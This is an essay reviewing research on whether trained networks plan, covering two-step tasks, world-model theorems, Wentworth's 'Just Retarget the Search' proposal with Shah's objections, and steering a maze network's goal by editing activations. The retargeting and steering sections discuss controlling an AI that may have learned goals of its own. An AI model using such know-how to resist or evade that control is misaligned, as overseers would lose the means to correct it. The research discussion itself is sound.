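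The network's choices matched the planner's pattern perfectly, and fell to chance when the researchers withheld the reward input. This shows that a model-free training method can produce a network that behaves quite differently from the method itself. But the transitions were the same in every episode, so the network could have worked like either of the agents that mimic a planner, and the researchers suspect that it did. They expect more varied training to produce something closer to real planning, and cite earlier recurrent networks that learned to approximate dynamic programming on random mazes.

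*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-dimensional arena for testing artificial agents, with food, walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. Its 900 tasks are based on animal research and cover spatial reasoning, working memory, number and tool use. In one task on tracking hidden objects, the agent is frozen in place while a reward drops behind a wall, and must then find it. Children can play the same tasks, so researchers can compare them directly with artificial agents.

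The agents that originally competed on the tasks had not seen them before. Success on unseen tasks is good evidence that an agent hasn't memorised the answers, but whether it is evidence of planning depends on the task. An agent that goes behind the wall could be remembering where the reward disappeared, without comparing routes or predicting the effects of its actions.

The same problem arises with richer behaviour. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where the agent sees only a small area around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out temporarily, so it has to leave them and come back later. With their weights frozen, the agents explored new arenas in widening loops, then took direct routes back to patches they had found. They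 preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this planning-like, and it clearly takes memory, since agents without recurrence did much worse. But a rule such as "go back to the last good patch when hungry" could also produce direct returns. The researchers also trained a simple probe to predict an agent's past and future positions from its activations, to measure how far ahead it plans. However, an agent halfway along a straight path will probably soon be further along it, so its future positions can be predictable even if it never considered them.

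ForageWorld contains a natural kind of devaluation, because food matters less to an agent that has just eaten. But the agent experienced this change throughout training and receives its hunger level as an input, so a learned rule can handle it. A harder test would block the agent's usual path to a patch, let the agent see the obstacle from the far side, and then return the agent to the start. If it immediately took another route, that would be evidence that it had used the new information to work out where its old path led.

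### Maps and links in language models

Researchers have also given language models the two-step task. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented it in text and concluded that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) made the task a standard measure for comparing language models, presenting it as a story about finding treasure over 20 days. Both papers made the usual assumption that sensitivity to rare transitions indicates a model of the task, but a model-free table with four rows is also sensitive to them.

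*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) still makes a similar assumption in examining Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. It argues that any architecture able to do the two-step task must learn from feedback, remember its first choice until the outcome arrives, and evaluate actions using the transition structure. Akam and colleagues' simulations count against the last requirement, because their agents did well without meeting it. There is independent evidence that people plan, since their choices look less model-based when their working memory is overloaded.

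The term "latent learning" can mislead in a similar way. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on their own unchecked answers and then trained them with rewards. On average, this did slightly better than using rewards throughout. One model with 7 billion parameters averaged 55.6% instead of 54.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. But the improvement came from further training, and the consequences of the models' choices never changed, so the experiment does not test whether a trained model plans.

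In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) come closer to a revaluation test by changing what is inside the network. The psychologist Edward Tolman used the term "cognitive map" for the kind of internal representation that would let a rat work out a new route. The researchers gave 11 open-weight models short descriptions, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relationships the text didn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters generally answered correctly, even with made-up names.

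A model could answer by working out Carol's relation to Alice while reading and storing the result with Carol's name, or by storing the two links separately and joining them when someone asks. The first method resembles the successor representation, which stores distant consequences in advance, and the second resembles a planner.

To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues ran a second description in which Beth is Alice's mother and Carol is still Beth's daughter, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the statement about Carol, including her name, from this run into the original run. If the model had already stored Carol's relation to Alice, it should answer "sister". If it joins the links when asked, it should answer "granddaughter", because the original run still describes Beth as Alice's daughter. The models mostly gave the second kind of answer, with exceptions,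 especially with family trees, where some answers partly followed the description the activations were copied from.

This is better evidence than behaviour alone, because it shows which information an answer depends on. It suggests that these models can combine separately stored steps when needed, which is the part of the transition test that the successor representation fails. Combining steps this way would help an agent work out where an action leads, but planning requires more, and these models were not choosing between actions or weighing outcomes.

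The links don't have to form a consistent map either. Qin and colleagues edited a small number of a model's activations so that it named Beth as Alice's daughter but Daisy as Beth's mother. Each answer came from a different set of stored associations, so a model that answers correctly in one direction may not be able to use the same link in reverse.

### Are these tests worth borrowing?

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI researchers should learn from the mistakes of animal research. A badly designed test can hide an ability. Early studies concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, but the dogs had been following the container used to move the reward. Language models have failed at sums with large numbers partly because of how they split digits into tokens. A test can also make an animal or model seem to have an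 ability it lacks. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unconscious cues from its owner.

The history of the two-step task and the tool studies supports this argument. In both cases, critics identified a simpler process that could produce the same choices, and later researchers could design a test to exclude it. Lind's model and Akam and colleagues' agents are short programs, so AI researchers can run such programs on a network's task and see whether the programs pass before saying that the network plans.

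However, not all of these controls transfer to neural networks. Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about the two-step task, so it could follow a strategy that someone else worked out. Many trained networks also have frozen weights, so they can respond to a change only through their inputs and activations. A feed-forward game player with no memory between moves would fail the worked example after either swap because it cannot retain what it observed from states 3 and 4. It might still compare moves when its input contains the whole situation. Concluding from the failure that it cannot compare moves would be the kind of mistake that Voudouris and colleagues warn about with the dogs.

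Artificial networks also make some controls easier. An animal that has been through a reward swap may respond differently to a later transition swap. With a network, an experimenter can save its state just before either swap and test each swap on an identical copy.

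## The view that planning requires an internal model of the world

In reinforcement learning, planning traditionally means consulting a model of the environment to choose actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as working out the best policy from a goal and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. By this definition, breadth-first search on the nine-square board is planning because it reads its map, while a system that never consults anything like a map is not planning, even if it moves well.

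The best argument for requiring a model concerns actions the agent has never tried. Predicting their results requires some knowledge of how the environment behaves, which stored values for familiar actions don't provide. A model also keeps each fact about the world separate from the goal and from other facts, which is why only the full planner chose correctly after both swaps in the six-state example. Without the model requirement, a definition of planning may include any system whose choices turn out well.

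### Three meanings of "has a world model"

People who say that a network has a world model may mean any of three things:

- The network contains information about how actions change the world.
- It holds that information in a form from which it could predict the result of an action.
- It runs such predictions and compares actions by their results.

Suppose a lookup table lists a move for every start and goal on the nine-square board with the wall at B1, which takes 8 × 7 = 56 rows. For a piece at A1 with the goal at C1, the table gives "up", although C1 is two squares to the right. A reader who knows the rules can infer that something blocks B1. The table therefore contains information about the effects of moves, but it has no means of predicting them. A program that stores the map but still picks its moves by the distance rule has a usable model and does not use it. Breadth-first search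 stores the map and uses it to work out where sequences of moves lead.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a precise definition. Let w be a state of the world, and let α be the process of observation that turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

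φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here φ gives a simplified description of the world, and g reads a description from the activations. The equation requires the two descriptions to match, at least approximately. In Li and colleagues' example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera view of a living room, and the simplified description is the robot's position on a floor plan. Both functions must be simple because a complicated g could compute the position itself. g is often a linear probe.

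Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. If the input to a grid-playing network already lists the piece's coordinates, finding them in the activations is not evidence that the network learned them. A model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output, and "causal" if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Li and colleagues illustrate the causal condition with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that neuron's value changed the tone of the generated text to match. A "local" model holds only for some inputs, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most that anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

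This definition covers only the current state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions, and any simulation of them, to later work. A network could meet all their conditions by tracking where the piece is, without any information about where a move would take it. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean the part that planning needs, which is a bounded-error estimate of every transition probability.

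### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain an internal model of the world. Their proof derives the model from the agent's policy and the goals it receives, whereas planning derives a policy from a model and a goal.

The argument assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as part of its input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

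A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach A2 and move right, then be at B2 on the next step", and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal joins several sequences with "or", so the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. The theorem also uses a measure of regret, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best achievable performance, which Richens and colleagues express as a failure rate δ. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 48% of the time.

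The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training. It also doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences, unlike older theorems that derive beliefs and goals from rational choices.

### Reading a probability from the agent's first move

Suppose the nine-square board is slippery, so that moving right from A2 reaches B2 only 75% of the time and otherwise leaves the piece at A2. An outsider who doesn't know this figure can recover it by giving the agent a composite goal. The agent has to move right from A2 ten times, returning to A2 after each attempt. If its first move is up, it succeeds when at most k of the ten attempts reach B2, and if its first move is down, it succeeds when more than k do. The agent can't change how slippery the board is, so it should use its first move to pick the likelier result.

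| k | Chance that at most k attempts reach B2 | Chance that more than k do | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 92% | down |
| 6 | 22% | 78% | down |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | down |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | up |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | up |

The best possible agent switches from down to up at k = 8. The outsider divides 8 by the number of attempts, 10, and gets 0.8, fairly close to the true 0.75. The outsider needs only the agent's first move for each k, so nobody has to carry out the ten attempts.

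An imperfect agent makes the switching point less exact. At k = 7, the two results are almost equally likely, and picking the wrong one reduces the achievable success by only about a tenth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 can make that mistake, but the wrong choice at k = 6 or k = 8 would exceed its failure rate. It may therefore switch at either 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.7 or 0.8.

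For n attempts and a true probability p, the error is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so n attempts need a goal of depth 2n + 1. At a failure rate δ of 0.2, the formula limits the error in the example to 0.15 with ten attempts and 0.015 with 1,000. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If moving right had only a 1% chance of reaching B2, all ten attempts would miss about 90% of the time. The best agent would choose "at most k" even at k = 0, so the outsider would estimate the probability as zero. The 1% chance would affect the agent's choices only for deeper goals.

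Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 10, the average error fell from 0.17 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.07 for agents trained on 10,000. At a depth of 600, the better-trained agents' error was 0.03. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, each agent was a program that learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment tested whether an outsider can extract a model from behaviour, but not whether a model-free network would acquire one.

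### A table that passes the test

A table with eleven rows can cover every question about the slippery square. It gives "down" for k from 0 to 7 and "up" for k from 8 to 10. After the first move, a fixed rule brings the piece back to A2 and moves it right until it has made ten attempts. This system is optimal for the whole set of goals, and an outsider would extract the same 0.8 from it. Yet it never predicts where a move will lead or compares anything when it chooses.

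The theorem therefore proves that the agent's policy encodes a model of transitions. It does not show how the agent uses that model, or whether it uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which describes the result better because "need" suggests that the agent consults the model.

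Li and colleagues would probably deny that the table has a model. They consider a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a stored list of move sequences, and find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Even if a system performs perfectly, they also require its internal representation to meet their conditions. Richens and colleagues count a system as having a model if there is a method for extracting the transition probabilities. The two groups can therefore agree on all the facts about a network and still disagree about whether it has a model.

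One could reply that no real agent could store its answers in a table. The number of possible composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network that handles a large share of them must represent the environment more compactly. This is a reasonable argument that a very general agent holds its information in a usable form, but it relies on limits to the network's size, which the theorem doesn't assume. The compact form could also be a set of learned rules that the network never uses to simulate future states.

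The theorem does improve on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same purpose. The 1970 theorem supposedly shows that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. Even a controller that does the same thing in every state meets that condition.

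### Narrow agents and short horizons

If an agent pursues only one-step goals, its choices need not reveal any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, so the same optimal policy is compatible with any value of a given transition probability between 0 and 1. In a more ordinary environment, such an agent has to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not the probability that it will.

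The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with one long-term goal, because it depends on comparing the agent's choices across many goals. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal account of a mathematical paper, calculates how much an outsider can learn about the environment from an agent that maximizes a single reward. In almost every environment, each state has only one best action, so the policy carries log₂ m bits of information per state when there are m actions. An environment with eight states and four actions has 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 independent transition probabilities. The optimal policy provides 8 × log₂ 4 = 16 bits about them in total, which is far too little to specify them.

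This result assumes that the outsider initially considers all possible environments equally likely. It holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. The essay treats the figure as a lower limit on the information the agent must contain, but does not call it a world model. An agent may know much more than its behaviour reveals.

Most of the networks central to the dispute about learned planning are narrow in this sense. A chess network's goal is to win, and a Sokoban agent's goal is to put boxes on targets. Neither accepts a goal such as "make this transition at most seven times in ten". Both games also break the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because a captured piece doesn't return and a box pushed into a corner stays there. The theorem therefore can't establish whether these networks contain transition information. Researchers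 had to look for it in the Sokoban network's activations.

### Random choices and hidden states

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could answer every either-or question by flipping a coin, and an outsider would learn nothing from its answers. The extended theorem also gives a weaker guarantee. In the example with ten attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.15 to 0.36.

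Cifuentes also shows that goals much simpler than "at most k successes" are enough. The outsider can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. On the slippery square, four successes in a row have a probability of 0.75⁴ = 0.32, while a single failure has a probability of 0.25, so the best agent chooses the successes. Five in a row have a probability of 0.24, so it chooses the failure instead. From these two choices alone, the outsider can infer that the true probability of success is between about 0.72 and 0.76.

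A further extension covers partial observability, where the agent can't see the full state. The result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of the hidden states. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit A2 and move right ten times without knowing it. Its first move is the only choice that requires knowledge. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slow solutions might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

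Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that if episodes can restart, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations change. Restarts let an outsider recreate a history and query the agent repeatedly.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret, which suits real agents better because they do well on some goals and badly on others. Greater depth still reduces the error, but the guarantee is never tighter than the average regret. The result also covers random policies. When the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi gives it prediction tasks, each a bet on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions. An agent that does well on these bets must remember enough to distinguish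 histories that call for clearly different bets.

Nayebi's results include a limit on what the agent must know. An outsider can recover what would happen if the agent took an action, but generally not what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. More broadly, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of differences that don't affect how well it achieves its goals.

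### Which parts of the model the theorem guarantees

According to Richens and colleagues, even an agent that usually fails must have a highly accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 at great depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that this condition rarely holds. If an agent chooses deterministically from the current state and goal and is at all short of optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, at some depth, on which the agent exceeds that rate. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent with 95% of the best possible chance of completing a task once has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing it 100 times in a row.

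Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. For each, they build goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition's probability, and check whether the agent's choices fit a low failure rate. If they do, the transition is "certified", and the error in the extracted probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

This formula requires δ to be below one half. In one of their comparisons, at n = 100, it gives a limit of 0.67 percentage points, while the formula from Richens and colleagues gives 5.31.

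The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent performs poorly on a set of goals. Lu and colleagues prove that one can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so someone inferring the environment from that behaviour could end up with the false model. We also can't tell from poor performance whether the agent has the facts wrong or plans badly with the right facts.

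They illustrate this with an agent in a maze of 625 squares. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent found the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent was also built to plan with a learned model, so the difference in its behavior reflects where that model was accurate.

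Certification needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference. Researchers can therefore use it to audit an agent in an environment they already understand, but not to extract reliable facts about an unknown environment from a capable agent. Richens and colleagues had hoped that extracting such facts might help with safety.

### Predicting consequences by any means

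Bush and colleagues' definition of planning accepts any method of predicting consequences. The main argument for this is that a one-step model is only one way to make predictions. The successor representation, for example, predicts distant states without working through the steps that lead to them. A Sokoban player who knows that a box pushed into a corner stays there can reject that push because of its consequences, without simulating later moves. If the prediction guides the choice, it seems arbitrary to require that it come from a one-step model.

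This position also avoids a difficulty with networks that have no separate model. In the feed-forward network that spreads a mark from the goal, the connections between squares encode which moves are possible, but no component takes a square and an action and returns the next square. A strict model requirement would exclude this network, even though it searches. A looser requirement would include it, but would also remove most of the disagreement with Bush and colleagues.

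Under the looser version, "prediction" could cover any number that correlates with the future. A stored value predicts how much reward will follow a move, but not which events or states will follow. If that were enough, every model-free agent with stored values would count as planning. A workable compromise is to require predictions of particular events or states, and evidence that the agent's choice would change if those predictions changed. The agent would then have to use its predictions, but wouldn't need a one-step simulator.

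Rodney Brooks made a more radical objection in 1991, which Richens and colleagues discuss. He argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from repeatedly sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations. This works well where an agent can correct its mistakes, such as by walking around an obstacle it has bumped into, but much less well in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The theorem counts against the idea that a very general agent could do without information about its environment. It does not refute Brooks's claim about explicit representations, because the eleven-row table has none.

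### Agents that leave a simulator unused

Access to an accurate world model doesn't guarantee planning. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models on four kinds of interactive task, including Sokoban. Before each real action, a model could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so bad predictions could not explain poor results.

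Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for two. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases, and its success rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every case, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. There were gains on particular tasks, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

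Models that called the simulator more often on a task tended to fail more. That may partly be because they called it when they were already doing badly, but the records show other problems. Some models kept making new plans without progressing, and others misread the simulated results. Many used the simulator to confirm a single idea instead of comparing several. Qian and colleagues suggest having the model propose alternatives and simulate each one, which is close to the traditional definition of planning.

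None of the tested models was newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better. The simulator was also an external tool, and a network might use knowledge in its own weights more readily than a tool it has to call. Still, the models that ran the simulator and then ignored or misread the result met every part of the model condition except the last, which is that the prediction decides the action.

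## The view that real search can be given a new goal

John Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. On the nine-square board, breadth-first search does this on a small scale, but the stored values do not.

Wentworth's example is a colleague who, over a couple of years, built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. The colleague did most of these jobs only once, so practice at each one can't explain the results. Such jobs also involve gathering information and carrying out plans, but the definition covers only finding the plan. It doesn't require a method that works on every possible problem, which would take far too much computation.

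### Searching without listing whole plans

Like *Searching for Search*, Wentworth denies that people usually plan by "babble and prune", Wentworth's term for generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store knows there are a dozen stores around, so the choice of store can wait. Their calendar is tight, so they look for a free time first. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so they prefer a time just before they go home. They pick the store last, choosing one near wherever they will be.

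If a planner had 40 possible times, 12 stores and 5 routes to each store, there would be 2,400 complete plans to check. Choosing a time, then a store, then a route would take at most 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 checks, provided that no later choice forced the planner to go back.

Leon Lang objected in a comment that each of those steps still seems to involve listing options, since somebody or something has to go through the stores. Wentworth agreed that listing is fine for a small subproblem. Listing fails on large problems because good plans become a tiny fraction of all plans as the number of separate choices grows, so most of the work is breaking the problem up.

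This kind of search needs heuristics to decide what to settle first, and heuristics are usually specialised. Wentworth proposes generating them by problem relaxation. The grocery shopper at first ignores every constraint except time, solves that easier problem, and then adds the other constraints back. Because this method works on any problem with constraints, a general search could produce its own heuristics as it needs them.

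Wentworth also argues that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, "find a free time first" helps with planning meetings, holidays and trips to the cinema. The Manhattan distance on the board is useful for any pair of squares. The constraints that produce these heuristics, such as scarce time or the layout of the roads, stay the same when the goal changes, so the heuristics remain useful. If that is generally true, a search can be fast and still accept new goals.

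Oliver Sourbut pointed out that the definition seems to include the least-squares formula, which Sourbut does not count as search. Wentworth could exclude the formula only by saying that fitting lines covers too narrow a range of problems, but the definition doesn't specify how broad the range must be.

### General search and planning tied to one task

General search differs from planning for a single task in its retargetability, meaning that it can work toward a different goal. This difference may not show in behaviour.

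Suppose that in the earlier example of a feed-forward network that spreads a mark outward from the goal, the wall is always at B1 and the goal is always C2. The first layer marks C2 whatever the input, so nobody can give the network a new goal through its input. But an experimenter could erase that mark and put one on A3 instead. If the later layers spread the new mark correctly and guide the piece to A3, the network contains retargetable machinery, even though it has only ever used that machinery for one goal.

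The later layers might also have learned less. To solve the board for C2, the mark only has to travel away from C2, which requires nine of the 18 one-way links between neighbouring open squares. Training for C2 alone doesn't reward learning the other nine. A network with only those nine links plays perfectly from every square. But if the experimenter moves the mark to A3, it stays there, because every link at A3 leads into that square. By the standard in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, there is a good case that both networks search, but only the first network's search could serve another goal.

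### The proposal to retarget the search

Retargetability matters to some AI safety researchers because it might give them a way to control a system. In Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the proposal is to find the search inside a trained AI and point it at a goal that people choose. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search", and it depends on two assumptions:

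- The AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming it at, such as human values or what its user intends. Wentworth expects this from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts.
- Training has produced a general-purpose search inside the AI, as the arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization* predict.

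Given both, researchers would identify the concept and the search, then rewire the search or set its input to aim it at the concept. This would remove the worry that the AI has learned a goal of its own, but people would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers might also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search could do harm.

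The proposal fails if the second assumption is false. Wentworth suggests that a system without retargetable search might be less dangerous anyway, but that depends on whether dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which nobody has shown.

### Shah's doubts and Wentworth's answers

Rohin Shah, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, doubted that the systems people worry about will contain a retargetable search. Shah regarded the prediction that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. Like Vendrov, he considered search inefficient compared with heuristics. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its success would depend mostly on which plans it proposes.

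This last point is a serious problem for retargeting. Suppose a maze network proposes ten routes, all leading to the top-right corner because training rewarded it for going there. Changing how it scores the routes won't get it to the bottom-left corner, since none of the ten goes there. An experimenter who edits only the objective could then conclude that the network wasn't searching, when the failure came from its proposals.

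Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and that A-star uses heuristics but is still a search. Shah answered that retargeting A-star means changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that a powerful system's heuristics would be highly specialised. Wentworth again appealed to relaxation and claimed that many heuristics don't depend on the goal.

Shah then described two possible designs. In one, the whole AI is a single search with one permanent goal. Shah saw no reason for such a search to stay general, because training would fill it with shortcuts that suit that goal, as in the network whose mark can only travel away from C2. In the other, the AI formulates many smaller problems and passes each to a search routine. That routine has to accept different goals, but it isn't clear which of them is the AI's own goal, or what an experimenter should replace.

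Wentworth had the second design in mind, in which a routine solves problems by breaking them into smaller problems. Such a routine has to call itself with new goals, so it must be retargetable to work at all. The experimenter should change only the goal of the outermost call and let the routine set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail there, but expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they trained on, with search in a minor role.

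They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted it, even given full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already take on quite arbitrary jobs. He said the result would be very unlike a normal human, because most people run on habit most of the time, while a retargeted person would pursue one thing single-mindedly. On Wentworth's account, then, a system can contain a retargetable search that explains little of its ordinary behaviour.

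### What Stockfish would lose

Another commenter used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to make the efficiency objection. Stockfish combines a search that could be given a new goal with specialised ways of judging who is winning. It can also consult endgame tables, which store the results of best play for positions with few pieces left. The commenter imagined giving it the goal of maximizing the largest number of pawns it ever has. The judgments about winning would no longer help, and someone would have to recompute the tables from scratch.

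The example needs a small correction, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. A goal such as keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40 makes the same point. Stockfish's rules for generating legal moves and looking ahead would still work, but it would waste most of its computation on lines that a program built for the new goal would skip immediately. The commenter expects this waste to multiply the computation that search needs, just as random sorting needs many times more than a good sorting algorithm, and so expects training to favour specialised systems.

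One reply was that the AIs to worry about are those that can handle a wide range of new tasks, and these must already have machinery that transfers between goals. Another was that a retargeted system could be inefficient and still good enough. The objector thought the efficiency gap would be too large for that if other systems kept their specialised goals.

The Stockfish case suggests that search can be more or less retargetable. The program could still search with a new goal, but it would lose much of its skill. Wentworth's claim that heuristics are mostly independent of the goal seems plausible for navigating a city, but much less so for chess, where a strong evaluation consists mostly of knowledge about what wins. Anyone who claims that a network's search is retargetable therefore has to say how much skill would remain after the goal changed.

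### A table indexed by goal

A system can accept new goals without searching. The 56-row table for the nine-square board takes the goal as an input and always returns a good move. If the table returns a whole route instead of one move, it fits Wentworth's definition as well as breadth-first search does on that board. Reinforcement learning researchers often train goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as part of their input, and such a policy could be a compressed version of this table.

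It could also follow a simple rule. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that learns representations of states and of its goal. When the researchers started the agent closer to the goal, it headed for the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even where a shorter path led straight to the goal. An agent that compared routes by length would have taken the shorter path, but this one often made the detour in successful runs.

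One reply to the table objection is that no table can cover every goal in a rich environment. But a mixture of memory and good rules could still cover many, so the experimenter has to test the system on goals that were absent from training and on goals where a simple rule would fail.

### Changing the goal in the prompt

The easiest way to give a language model a new goal is to ask for it in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of grids with a goal square. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal every time.

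The model's training still affected how it pursued the goal in the prompt. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. These results show that the model follows a goal given in its prompt, but they don't show how it finds its moves. The model could also write out its reasoning before each move.

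The same researchers tried to move the goal inside the model by copying in activations from a run with the goal or the agent in another place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the map or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the map is close to giving the model a different map. A probe could read the goal's approximate position from a single middle layer at the formatting tokens, but single-layer edits at those tokens had no effect.

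### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had more success with a smaller network. It had learned by reinforcement to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the corner.

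About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high values where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's position, though other information in them also has some effect.

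They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place they chose. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

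The chance of following the whole direct path can be much lower than these scores. For a square ten steps away with a score of 0.647, the chance of doing so without a wrong move or a pause is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 it is 2.6%. The network could still reach the square after a wrong move or a pause, but the measure doesn't count this. The edits also worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner, where the network tends to go without them.

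The researchers also could not use the same vector to both strengthen and weaken a goal. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it.

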